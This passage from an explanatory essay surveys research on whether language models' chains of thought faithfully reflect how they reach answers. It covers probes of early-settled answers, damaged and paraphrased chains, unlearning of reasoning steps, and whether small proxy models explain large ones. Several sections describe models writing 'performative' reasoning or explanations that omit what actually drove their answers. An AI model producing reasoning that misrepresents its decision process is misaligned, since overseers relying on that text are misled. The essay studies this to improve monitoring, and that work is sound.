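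Larger reasoning models show something similar over the course of a single chain. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answers of the full DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B in three ways. They used a probe to read the likely answer from the activations at each point. They also made the model stop and answer at that point, as in Lanham's first test. Finally, they had a separate model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the text had committed to.

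On MMLU, the broad exam, the probe and the forced answers were accurate long before the text reader could name an answer. On the much harder GPQA questions, all three began near chance and improved together. The team measured the difference between how fast the probe and the text reader gained accuracy, with zero meaning that they improved at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations even on hard questions.

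Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model's answer is settled early. In their example, R1 is over 90% confident from the start about the meaning of "New World Order", but writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times. This seems to be for show, but a model checking a strong guess might write the same thing.

Such a check succeeded in another example, where R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. R1 at first favoured the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. Someone who had stopped the model when the probe reached 90% would have wrongly concluded that the rest of the reasoning had no effect on the answer.

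Boppana's team also counted the places where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of the steps in chains where the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, and 4.5% of the steps in the others. The team takes this as a sign that such moments are genuine. The difference partly supports that, but R1 also wrote "reconsiderations" when it seemed to have no internal doubt. These moments also did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's reading. In R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations tended to follow the changes, while in GPT-OSS the written change of mind tended to come first.

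Much of the text R1 wrote on MMLU had little effect on its accuracy. When the team stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the accuracy with 68% fewer tokens.

### How models respond to damaged chains

In Lanham's second test, an unchanged answer counts as a sign that the model ignored its chain. But newer models often keep the same answer because they find and correct the added mistake. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly finished solutions to school mathematics problems, some with an arithmetic error added. The error cut the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 95% to 39%, and that of GPT-4o-mini from 98% to 73%. GPT 5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't fall at all.

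The printed responses are of three kinds. GPT-4o-mini received a solution containing 42 + 14 = 54, carried the 54 forward and got the wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash received 40 − 7 = 89, called this a typo and continued with 33. Mistral Large received the same error, wrote that it would review the solution and correct any mistakes, and calculated 33 without identifying the error. A test that records only whether the answer changed would not distinguish the last two responses. If Mistral Large had also left out its opening remark, even someone reading the text might have missed the correction.

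In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) damaged chains of thought that the models had written themselves, whereas the previous study damaged text in the prompt. They tested nine open reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They cut each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, changed the text there in one of seven ways, and had the same model continue from that point eight times. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of a chain on an unrelated topic.

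Most models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts on nearly every problem. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well. Early damage did more harm than late damage. After a passage about slavery appeared in a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote "Let me refocus" and returned to the problem. Expressions of doubt made up about 15% of sentences in undamaged chains. They became much more common right after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences.

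A model can express doubt without having found an error. The same model also wrote "Wait" after a correct step that another model had supplied, then confirmed that the step was right, so it may have been reacting to unfamiliar writing as much as to mistakes. But the written doubt does seem to help. On the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after an early switch to an unrelated topic raised the recovery rate by an average of 20.5 percentage points, though adding it after a wrong step raised the rate by only about one point.

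Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model reworded the whole chain up to the cut, the share of later sentences expressing doubt fell to under 8%, and seven of the nine models wrote less than they originally had. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including the deliberate errors. In Lanham's result, by contrast, rewording made almost no difference. The paraphrases kept the meaning but removed the hesitations, and the models continued in the same confident style. For these models, both the style and the content of the text affected the result, but nothing suggests that the original wording contained a secret code.

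Von Recum and colleagues also had one model continue another's damaged chain from the 30% mark. QwQ-32B recovered 97.1% of the time from chains begun by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which recovered only 67.1% of the time from chains begun by QwQ-32B. Recovery depended mainly on the continuing model and little on the text it inherited.

### Telling idle text from repaired text

An unchanged answer is ambiguous because most tests vary only one thing. Removing the chain shows whether the model needs it. Inserting an error and demanding an immediate answer shows whether the text can mislead the model. Inserting the error and letting the model continue shows whether it can recover. Together, these would separate the main possibilities:

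| Chain removed | Error, immediate answer | Error, model continues | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | The text was idle |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | Same answer | The model used the text and repaired it |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer changes | The model used the text and didn't repair it |
| Same answer | Answer changes | Either | The model had an answer, but the text could override it |

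Cox's results on anachronisms fit the last row. Von Recum's experiments cover only the third column, so they can't show how many of the recovered answers the models could have given without any reasoning. That number is probably small for olympiad mathematics but may be large for school arithmetic.

Removing the chain can give results that seem to conflict. Qwen 2.5 3B got 83% of Cox's logic questions right with reasoning and 72% without, so some of the correct answers must have depended on the reasoning. But when the team replaced the chain with an ellipsis, none of the 50 answers they checked changed. The ellipsis prompt still contained worked examples with full reasoning, which may have helped the model answer directly.

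An investigator could also delete the sentences in which a model corrects an error and check whether the answer becomes wrong. If it does, the correction happened in the text. If the answer stays right, the model already had the right value in its activations, and the written correction at most reported it. The experiments with "Wait" and with paraphrasing are similar, but they change the model's general tendency to recheck its work rather than one particular correction.

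When a model's answer is known early, the questions where that answer is wrong help show whether the later reasoning checks it or only justifies it. Reasoning that only justifies would leave the wrong answers unchanged, while reasoning that checks would correct more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. R1's reasoning corrected a wrong answer in the Python example, which shows that checking can happen, but not how often. To measure that, a study would have to record the early answers to many questions and compare the number of corrections with the number of new errors.

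### Making a model forget a step

A chain of thought that the model doesn't need could still correctly describe how it reached its answer. Someone who knows a route by heart can write accurate directions without needing to read them on the way. Editing the text can't reveal this kind of faithfulness, because the relevant knowledge is in the model's weights, which the edit doesn't change.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the model's weights. They take one sentence from a model's chain and briefly train the model to make that sentence's content words less likely. The altered model then answers the original question directly, without reasoning. If its answer changes, they conclude that the model had been using the knowledge in that sentence. They repeat this for each sentence,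 starting from the original model each time, and count the chain as faithful if forgetting any one sentence changes the answer. Some chains that failed the hint test in Zaman and Srivastava's study passed other measures, including this one.

Forgetting could also change answers simply by damaging the model. To check for this, the team asked each altered model 20 other questions from the same set. On average, at least 94.8% of the answers stayed the same, and scores on MMLU barely changed.

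Across four models of up to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, making the model forget a step changed the answer for between 22% and 71% of the reasoning chains. In most cases, inserting a mistake, as in a version of Lanham's test, changed the answer for fewer chains. For Llama 3.2 3B on hard school science questions, forgetting a step changed the answer for 64% of the chains, and inserting a mistake did so for 31%. Sometimes inserting a mistake changed more answers. For Phi-3 on questions that require several facts, it did so for 50% of the chains, compared with 22% for forgetting a step.

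Tutek and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound. An answer might stay the same after the training because the chain was unfaithful, but also because the training failed to remove the knowledge or because the model had another valid way to reach it. Their method works only on questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, so it leaves out the cases where the answer depends most on the chain.

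The figures could also be too high, because a chain passes if forgetting any one of its sentences changes the model's answer, and some sentences simply state the answer. Making a model forget "so the answer is B" could turn it away from B even if it had never used the argument for B. In one published example, forgetting the sentence that stated the prediction lowered the probability of that answer, but so did forgetting two sentences of background information.

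The team also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of making the model forget those steps, so readers were poor judges of which steps affected the model's answer.

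## Is a small model's stated reasoning more faithful than a large model's?

Lanham's 175-billion-parameter model relied little on its chain of thought for easy school science questions. The same questions are harder for a smaller model, so it may depend more on its written reasoning. If so, link one would be stronger in a small proxy than in a large one, and small proxies would have an advantage besides their lower price.

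### Why a small model might have to write more down

The argument has four premises:

1. A model can carry out only so many steps in sequence during one pass.
2. A smaller model has fewer layers, so fewer steps fit.
3. Steps that don't fit have to go into the text, where the next pass can use them.
4. Text that a model needs in this way shows how it reached its answer.

The limit on a single pass applies to the transformer, the standard design of language models, because its layers run in one direction and a result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure the longest run of computation a model can do without a readable step in between. They break the network into operations on at most two numbers and count how many must happen one after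 another. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums.

Their upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models rise much more slowly than model size:

| Model | Parameters | Longest unwritten sequence (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 steps |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 steps |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 steps |
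| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 steps |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only 2.6 times the depth. A formula from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, shows why. They use a slightly different way of counting, and for a standard transformer they get roughly

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the lists of numbers that pass between them, and S is the number of tokens in the text. With d = 4,096 and S = 131,072, the bracket is 48 + 17 + 17 = 82. Doubling d raises it to 86, so the model becomes much larger but only 5% deeper. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. The premise that smaller models have shallower passes is therefore true, but the difference is modest. The premise fails for designs that feed activations back into the model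 without turning them into words, because even a small model with such a design can do long unwritten computations.

A large model might write less because it can store more facts and do more work in parallel, as well as because it is deeper. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a theoretical result that the best length for a chain of thought falls as a model grows, because the model's internal states capture more of the task.

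Making a small model write everything down has drawbacks. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* argues that some steps, such as recalling a fact, are much more efficient inside a pass than in text. The project behind it tried to shift computation into the text by training DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student to stop at an earlier layer when the next token was easy to predict. The most aggressive setting skipped 22.4% of the layers on average, but the coherence of the output, as graded by GPT-5, fell from 8.9 to 1.1 out of 10. A milder setting skipped 6.4% and scored 7.5. According to the project, such a model might also learn to write filler that looks like reasoning to justify a decision made in its first layers. This is a problem for the fourth premise because a shortage of internal steps may force a model to write something without forcing it to write down everything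 that affected the answer.

### Larger models relied less on their text

Lanham and colleagues tested the idea on a series of models of up to 175 billion parameters. They counted how often each model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and took frequent agreement as a sign that the chain of thought had little effect on the answer. On seven of the eight question sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one.

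The trend did not hold for the smallest models. On six of the sets, the 13-billion-parameter model also changed its answer more often than smaller models did. Those smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and the team suspected that they couldn't yet use it.

The team then had the models add lists of 2 to 16 numbers, each with two or three digits. Larger models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and each model did so more often when the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning, such as for a medical decision, may have to choose a less capable model than the best available, especially for easy tasks.

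That advice is about which model should do the task. If a hospital uses the 13-billion-parameter model to make a decision, it can read that model's reasoning as an account of the decision. If the larger model makes the decision and the smaller one only explains it, link two also has to hold.

### How accuracy affects the measure

Low reliance on the chain of thought is partly a consequence of high accuracy, because a model that is usually right without reasoning has few wrong answers for reasoning to correct. If it gets 96% of questions right both with and without reasoning, its answers must match on at least 92% of them, whatever the chain of thought did. On Lanham's algebra problems, where accuracy was 28% without reasoning and 43% with it, there is no such minimum.

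Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison on three families of open models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They found a similar pattern in two of them, but with the turning point below 13 billion parameters. It came at about 1 billion in the Pythia family, while in Llama 2 reliance on the text fell with size starting from the smallest model, which has 7 billion.

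They also found that some weak models kept their answers for a trivial reason: they preferred a particular letter, whatever the question. To correct for this, the team shuffled the answer options and checked how often a model picked the same letter again:

normalised score = share of same answers with and without reasoning ÷ share of same letters after shuffling

A model that always picks A scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1. Suppose a better model keeps its answer 90% of the time. With four options, the correct one lands on the same letter after about a quarter of the shuffles, so this model scores about 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6. A higher score is meant to indicate less faithful reasoning, so the correction makes the weak models look more faithful than the better ones. The normalised score also correlated strongly with accuracy, which accounted for 74% of the variation (R² = 0.74). The team therefore warned against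 using changes of answer to measure faithfulness.

The warning is sound, but part of that correlation comes from the correction. An accurate model follows the content of the options, so the letter it chooses changes when the options are reordered, and this alone raises its normalised score. Before the correction, R² was only 0.025. Two sets of mostly correct answers must agree on at least some questions, which is a better reason for caution.

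Bentham and colleagues also suggested that capable models may store the content of their written steps in their weights and could use it without writing it out. Tutek and colleagues later tested this idea by making models forget individual steps.

Other measures can favour the larger model because of its accuracy. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared automatic metrics with human judgements of whether chains of thought were faithful. Of the chains people marked as unfaithful, 69% ended in a wrong answer. Answer correctness alone (AUC 0.696) identified these chains at least as well as any of the metrics did. Smaller models usually make more mistakes, so they would tend to look less faithful by such judgements. But the annotators couldn't observe the model's computation, and may sometimes have mistaken bad reasoning for unfaithful reasoning.

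### Larger models named the right factors more often

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' explanations mention what changed the answer. They used 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. In each trial they inserted an adjective or adverb into a question, checked whether the answer changed, and searched the new explanation for the inserted word.

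In one question, Qwen2.5-72B was given a description of an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and had to judge whether it followed that the man was outdoors. The model put almost all its probability on the answer that the text left this open. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", its answer switched to yes, with 93.8% probability. Its explanation cited the man sweeping the ground and did not mention the word "greyish".

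Siegel's team also looked at the inserted words that made no difference, because a model could mention every influential word by repeating the whole question. Their *phi-CCT* is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. It is 1 if the model mentions exactly the words that changed its answer, and 0 if its mentions are unrelated to the words' effects.

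Suppose the team inserts 1,000 words, of which 100 change the answer. These are invented figures for one model with two different instructions:

| Instruction | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.42 |
| Be comprehensive | 90 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 0.24 |

The longer explanations mention 30 more of the words that mattered but also 360 more that didn't, so the phi-CCT falls. The phi-CCT thus depends on how rare influential words are, which is a drawback. The second measure, *F-AUROC*, avoids this by plotting the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, with a point for each of several explanation lengths. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The two rows above together give about 0.81, so the model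 gets credit for being able to write both kinds of explanation.

Within each family, larger models had a higher F-AUROC than smaller ones, and every measure the team used rose with accuracy on the task. The test checks only whether the explanation contains the inserted word, so it misses synonyms and counts a mention even if the explanation describes the word as irrelevant.

Siegel and colleagues also suggest that on common-sense questions, a competent model's real reason is likely to be the one a person would give. A larger model could therefore score better because it answers for more sensible reasons, even if it is no better at reporting them. The results may not apply when a model's real reason is one people would disapprove of.

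*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found a less regular pattern in 18 newer models. It measured how much a model's explanation helped other models predict that model's answers to similar cases. The first column of figures shows the net share of the predictors' errors that explanations removed. The second shows how often an explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer.

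| Model | Errors removed | Misled every predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The first measure rose with each increase in size across the six Qwen 3 models. In the Gemma family, almost all the improvement came between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.5%, the highest of all 18 models. The proprietary models showed no clear trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the middle model of its family, did better than both Haiku and Opus. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size stops mattering much beyond a modest level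 of ability.

Random variation may account for some of the small models' low scores, since nobody can fully predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. Even a predictor that always gave Qwen 3 32B's most common answer would have removed only 77.8% of the errors. The team ran this check on two of the larger open models but not on the smallest ones.

The averages also hide some bad failures. On moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit, explanations from all four Gemma models made the predictions worse. The 12-billion-parameter model scored −30.4%.

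### Why the results conflict

Siegel and colleagues distinguish *causal faithfulness*, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where the text reflects how the model made its decision. Lanham and Bentham measured the first, while Siegel and Mayne looked for evidence of the second. Greater ability can lower causal faithfulness while raising explanatory faithfulness.

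A large model might not need its written reasoning to answer an easy science question, yet still state the fact that decided its answer. It would do badly on Lanham's measure and well on Siegel's. A small model might need every line of its reasoning, but a word like "greyish" could affect one of those lines without the model mentioning it. The argument for small models fails because an answer can depend on the reasoning even when the reasoning leaves out part of the cause.

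### What this means for a proxy's size

The evidence gives no general reason to expect a small proxy's explanations to be more faithful than a large model's. The smallest models are a poor choice because, in both of Mayne's open families, explanations from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters were much less informative than those from larger models. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, is in this range, although Mayne's team didn't test it. Above that size, families differ enough that an investigator would learn more from testing the candidates on the task than from comparing their parameter counts.

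A harder task can make a model depend on its written reasoning, so an investigator who wants that dependence may not need a smaller model. GPQA had this effect on DeepSeek-R1.

Choosing a small proxy because it has to write more can also weaken link two. Suppose the target can add eight numbers in one pass, while the proxy has to add them in pairs and write down each subtotal. The proxy's text may accurately record its own working. But it writes the subtotals because it can't add all eight numbers at once, so they may describe steps the target never took.

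## Do two models that give the same answers reach them the same way?

Someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell that the target and the proxy had added the eight numbers in different ways. The same can happen with any kind of decision, as an invented example shows.

### One refusal, two reasons

Suppose a bank's model, the target, approves a loan if the applicant has a postcode in the north of the city and refuses it otherwise. A stand-in approves anyone who earns over 40,000 a year and ignores the postcode. Most people in the north earn more than that and most people in the south earn less, so the two rules seldom conflict:

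| Applicants | Number | Target | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, high income | 48 | Approves | Approves |
| North, low income | 3 | Approves | Refuses |
| South, high income | 2 | Refuses | Approves |
| South, low income | 47 | Refuses | Refuses |

The models agree on 95 of 100 applicants, so the stand-in has a fidelity of 95%. An investigator who trusts it would tell a refused applicant in the south that she earns too little, but the target would still refuse her if she doubled her income.

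Suppose the investigator switches every applicant's postcode from north to south or the reverse, and changes nothing else. The target reverses all 100 of its answers and the stand-in reverses none, so they now agree only on the five applicants they disagreed about before. If the investigator switches the incomes as well, agreement returns to 95, because the edited applicants look like ordinary ones again.

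More applicants of the ordinary kinds wouldn't show which rule a model uses. Two features with two values each make four kinds of applicant, and a rule has to approve or refuse each kind, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. A sample of only the two common kinds, however large, would fit four of them perfectly: postcode alone, income alone, both together, or either one. Only the mixed kinds can tell these four apart, and a real prompt has far more than two features that tend to occur together.

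The five mixed applicants in the table show that the rules differ, but an investigator could easily dismiss them as noise. One safeguard is to use a stand-in only where both models give the same answer. Liu's team did this with GPT-4o, alongside a statistical check. By itself, the safeguard would discard the five cases that reveal the difference and keep the 95 in which the explanation is wrong.

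Editing a model's input shows which features it responds to, but two models could respond identically to every edit and still compute their answers differently. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an exact example from two tiny networks in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. In one, four units feed back into each other, while in the other the signal passes down a chain. At a chosen delay between input and output, a given input produces each output with the same probability in both networks, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is in about 17 trials.

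### Must an explanation model be wrong somewhere?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation model can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. So a simpler explanation model must differ from the original on some inputs. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

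This argument works best against proxies that are meant to replace the whole model. A narrower claim, such as "changing the postcode would have changed this decision", can be true without predicting anything else the target does. But the 10% figure can also understate how often a proxy's reasons are wrong. The stand-in in the loan example mismatches the target on 5% of applicants, but its reason is wrong for every applicant. Rudin also points out that a model that performs almost identically to the original might use completely different features.

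Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to approximate it. Race mattered in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Even if Rudin is right, COMPAS could still treat groups unequally, but ProPublica's model would not have shown how.

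Some researchers avoid this question by defining faithfulness as agreement between outputs. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021), the target is DR-CAML, a neural network that reads hospital discharge summaries and assigns codes for diagnoses and procedures. The proxy is a set of 8,922 linear models, one for each code, trained on DR-CAML's predictions. The researchers call the proxy "faithful by design" because of this training, and say it would be perfectly faithful if its outputs on new summaries were identical to DR-CAML's.

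By the usual definition, that is fidelity. The proxy's fidelity was high by one measure, as its scores separated the codes that DR-CAML assigned from those it didn't with an AUC of 0.98 or more. The match was much poorer when the team used a cut-off to turn the scores into yes-or-no decisions, with an F1 of 0.42 across all decisions. F1 penalises both missed and surplus codes, and a perfect match scores 1. The team attributes the gap to the proxy's scores not being true probabilities.

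Link two fails here whatever the scores are, because the two models process text differently. The proxy adds up weights for the words in a summary and ignores their order. "Denies fever, reports pain" and "denies pain, reports fever" contain the same words, so the proxy has to give them the same codes. DR-CAML processes short runs of words and can treat the two differently. Even so, an automatic classifier rated 65 of the proxy's 99 explanations as plausible, compared with 48 of DR-CAML's.

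Wood-Doughty and colleagues reply to Rudin that no after-the-fact method is perfect, so researchers should measure whether a proxy is faithful enough, and check that both models agree on a prediction before explaining it. The loan stand-in would pass that check 95 times out of 100. They also make a sounder suggestion, that a hospital could use the linear models instead of DR-CAML where explanations matter more than accuracy. The explanations would then describe the models making the decisions, so link two would no longer matter.

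### Many models with the same accuracy

Statisticians knew long before language models that similarly accurate models can rely on different variables. Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon Effect, after a film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell different stories. Suppose a statistician has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. About 140,000 sets of five are possible, and usually many of the resulting equations are almost equally accurate. Breiman gives three whose errors are within 1% of each other. The first uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, and the second uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22. The third shares only variable 8 with the first and none with the second, so a reader would draw a different conclusion from each equation about which variables matter.

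Neural networks behaved the same way. Breiman trained a small one 100 times on the same simple data, with different random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. Rudin (2025) concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that statisticians can't determine which model generated their data. An investigator with a proxy has a similar problem, because the target is the process that generated the data. But the investigator can usually also test the target on inputs that would never occur naturally, such as the applicants with switched postcodes.

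D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the effect in larger systems. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. One experiment started with five copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They trained each copy 20 separate times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test.

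The team then tried harder tests designed to expose shortcuts. In the training data, for example, a sentence that repeats the words of another usually follows from it. A model that relies on this will wrongly accept that "the actor paid the doctor" follows from "the doctor paid the actor". On most of these tests, the 100 models' scores varied far more than on the standard test, and a model's standard score poorly predicted its score on the harder test. On HANS, which targets shortcuts such as word overlap, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.07.

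These models had the same design and training data, and nearly the same accuracy, but relied on shortcuts to different degrees. A proxy with a different size, maker and training history could differ from its target in many more ways. However, models with equal accuracy don't necessarily give the same answers. Two models that are each right 84% of the time could disagree on up to 32% of questions. D'Amour's result therefore shows the risk of choosing a proxy by its test score, while the loan example shows the risk of choosing one by how often it agrees with the target.

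### When the small model can't do the task in the same way

Link two can hold even if a small proxy has to write down steps that a large target does in one pass. For example, Claude seemed to represent Texas internally when it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. A small model might have to write "Dallas is in Texas" before it could answer. Its text would then describe a step that Claude also took without writing it down.

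Some small models can't do the task at all. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) summarises earlier findings that smaller models can't solve some arithmetic, symbolic and multi-step problems, however one prompts them. Small models can also lack very basic skills. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, gave models random sequences in which a pair of tokens such as "A B" was followed later by another "A", and tested whether they predicted "B". The 160-million-parameter Pythia model had no measurable mechanism for this, but the 1.4-billion-parameter one did.

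A proxy that can't do a task will sometimes match the target's answers by chance. If a target gets 100 hard four-option questions right and a proxy guesses on all of them, they will agree on about 25. If the proxy also writes a fluent argument for each guess, filtering for questions on which the two models agree will keep about 25 invented explanations.

During training, a larger model can rely on a cruder shortcut than a smaller one does. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) compared models of 86 million and 0.5 million parameters on a toy task about patterns of the form ABA and ABB. The larger model first relied on statistical regularities and only later developed a mechanism that treats A and B as abstract symbols. The smaller one took longer to learn but appeared to go directly to the symbolic mechanism. According to the study, this was because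 the smaller model had no room for the statistical solution.

### Small models can predict large ones

There is also evidence that models resemble one another, though some resemblance is to be expected from accuracy alone. If two models get shares a and b of a set of four-option questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, they will give the same answer on a share of

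a × b + (1 − a)(1 − b) ÷ 3

With a and b both at 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.003, or about 81%. Agreement above that level suggests that the models have something in common, but it may only be that the same questions are hard for both. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared right answers, since models can agree on a right answer just because it is right. But two models could also make the same mistake because their training data contained the same false claim, and still use that claim in different ways.

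In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether small models can show how a change in training data would affect a large one. They trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different collections of text and measured each model's *loss* on six test sets. Loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct text. The collections that gave models of 57 million parameters a low loss generally did the same for the largest models, which took 175 times more computation to train. The match was weaker for the smallest models on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

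The correlation held on two tests, HellaSwag and COPA, even where the small models did no better than random guessing. This is possible because a model's loss can fall while the option it ranks first stays the same. Suppose that after training on one collection of text, a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.20 and a large model gives it 0.50. After training on another collection, they give it 0.24 and 0.70. The small model may choose a wrong option both times, but its improvement still predicts the large model's.

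Khaddaj's result is evidence that small and large models' outputs change in similar ways. This makes small models useful for choosing training data, where only the effect on outputs matters. It gives little support to link two, because a model that performs at chance on a task can hardly be solving it by the same process as a model that succeeds. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports another such regularity, also in behaviour.

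### The same circuits at different sizes

To compare how two models reach their answers, researchers have to look inside both. They usually compare *circuits*, the sets of internal parts that are enough to do a particular task. Many of these parts are *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. To check a proposed circuit, researchers disrupt everything outside it and see whether the model still behaves as before.

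Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, give the best evidence for similarity. One of their tasks was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they found much the same procedure:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
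2. Others use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. The last heads copy "Mary" to the output or lower the probability of "John".

Disabling the heads responsible for each step generally removed more than 50% of the relevant effect, and more than 70% for the last step. The heads varied more than the procedure did. Larger models used more of them, and the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the others used in the first step. During training, individual heads in that model lost their roles and others took over, while the procedure stayed the same.

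This is evidence that the models work in similar ways, but only for a narrow range of cases. All the models belonged to one family with the same training data, and Tigges and colleagues traced the procedure across sizes in this detail only for the name task. They also chose tasks that small models can do, though the 70-million-parameter model never learned the name task. People use large models for harder tasks, and the team thinks it very possible that those would show a different pattern because they allow more kinds of solution.

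A different family can do even the name task in another way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a test of whether two models use the same algorithm that doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm. They make altered versions of each model by changing only parts that the task doesn't need. They then ask whether the activations of two versions of the same model are more alike than those of versions of different models. Each of n rounds includes one such comparison from each model's side, and s counts how often the versions of the same model are the closer pair:

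score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the models use different algorithms, versions of the same model should always be closer, so s = 2n and the score is 0. If they use the same algorithm, which pair is closer should be a matter of chance, so s is about n and the score is about 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks they had built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six algorithms, with 100 networks for each, and all six reached at least 96% accuracy. Networks that sorted the list averaged a score of 0.01 when compared with networks that counted its numbers, so the test could distinguish networks with similar accuracy. On the name task, the average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two. A small Pythia model could therefore be a reasonable stand-in for a larger Pythia model on this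 task, but a poor one for GPT-2. A few pairs from different families scored higher, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

Size is not a reliable guide within a family either. He and colleagues studied three models from one family that recall countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. They looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer more than 90% of the time. That set had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because a pair of heads that carried the answer 89% of the time would narrowly miss the cutoff. Equal accuracy didn't determine the circuit, but the counts don't show that the models used different algorithms.

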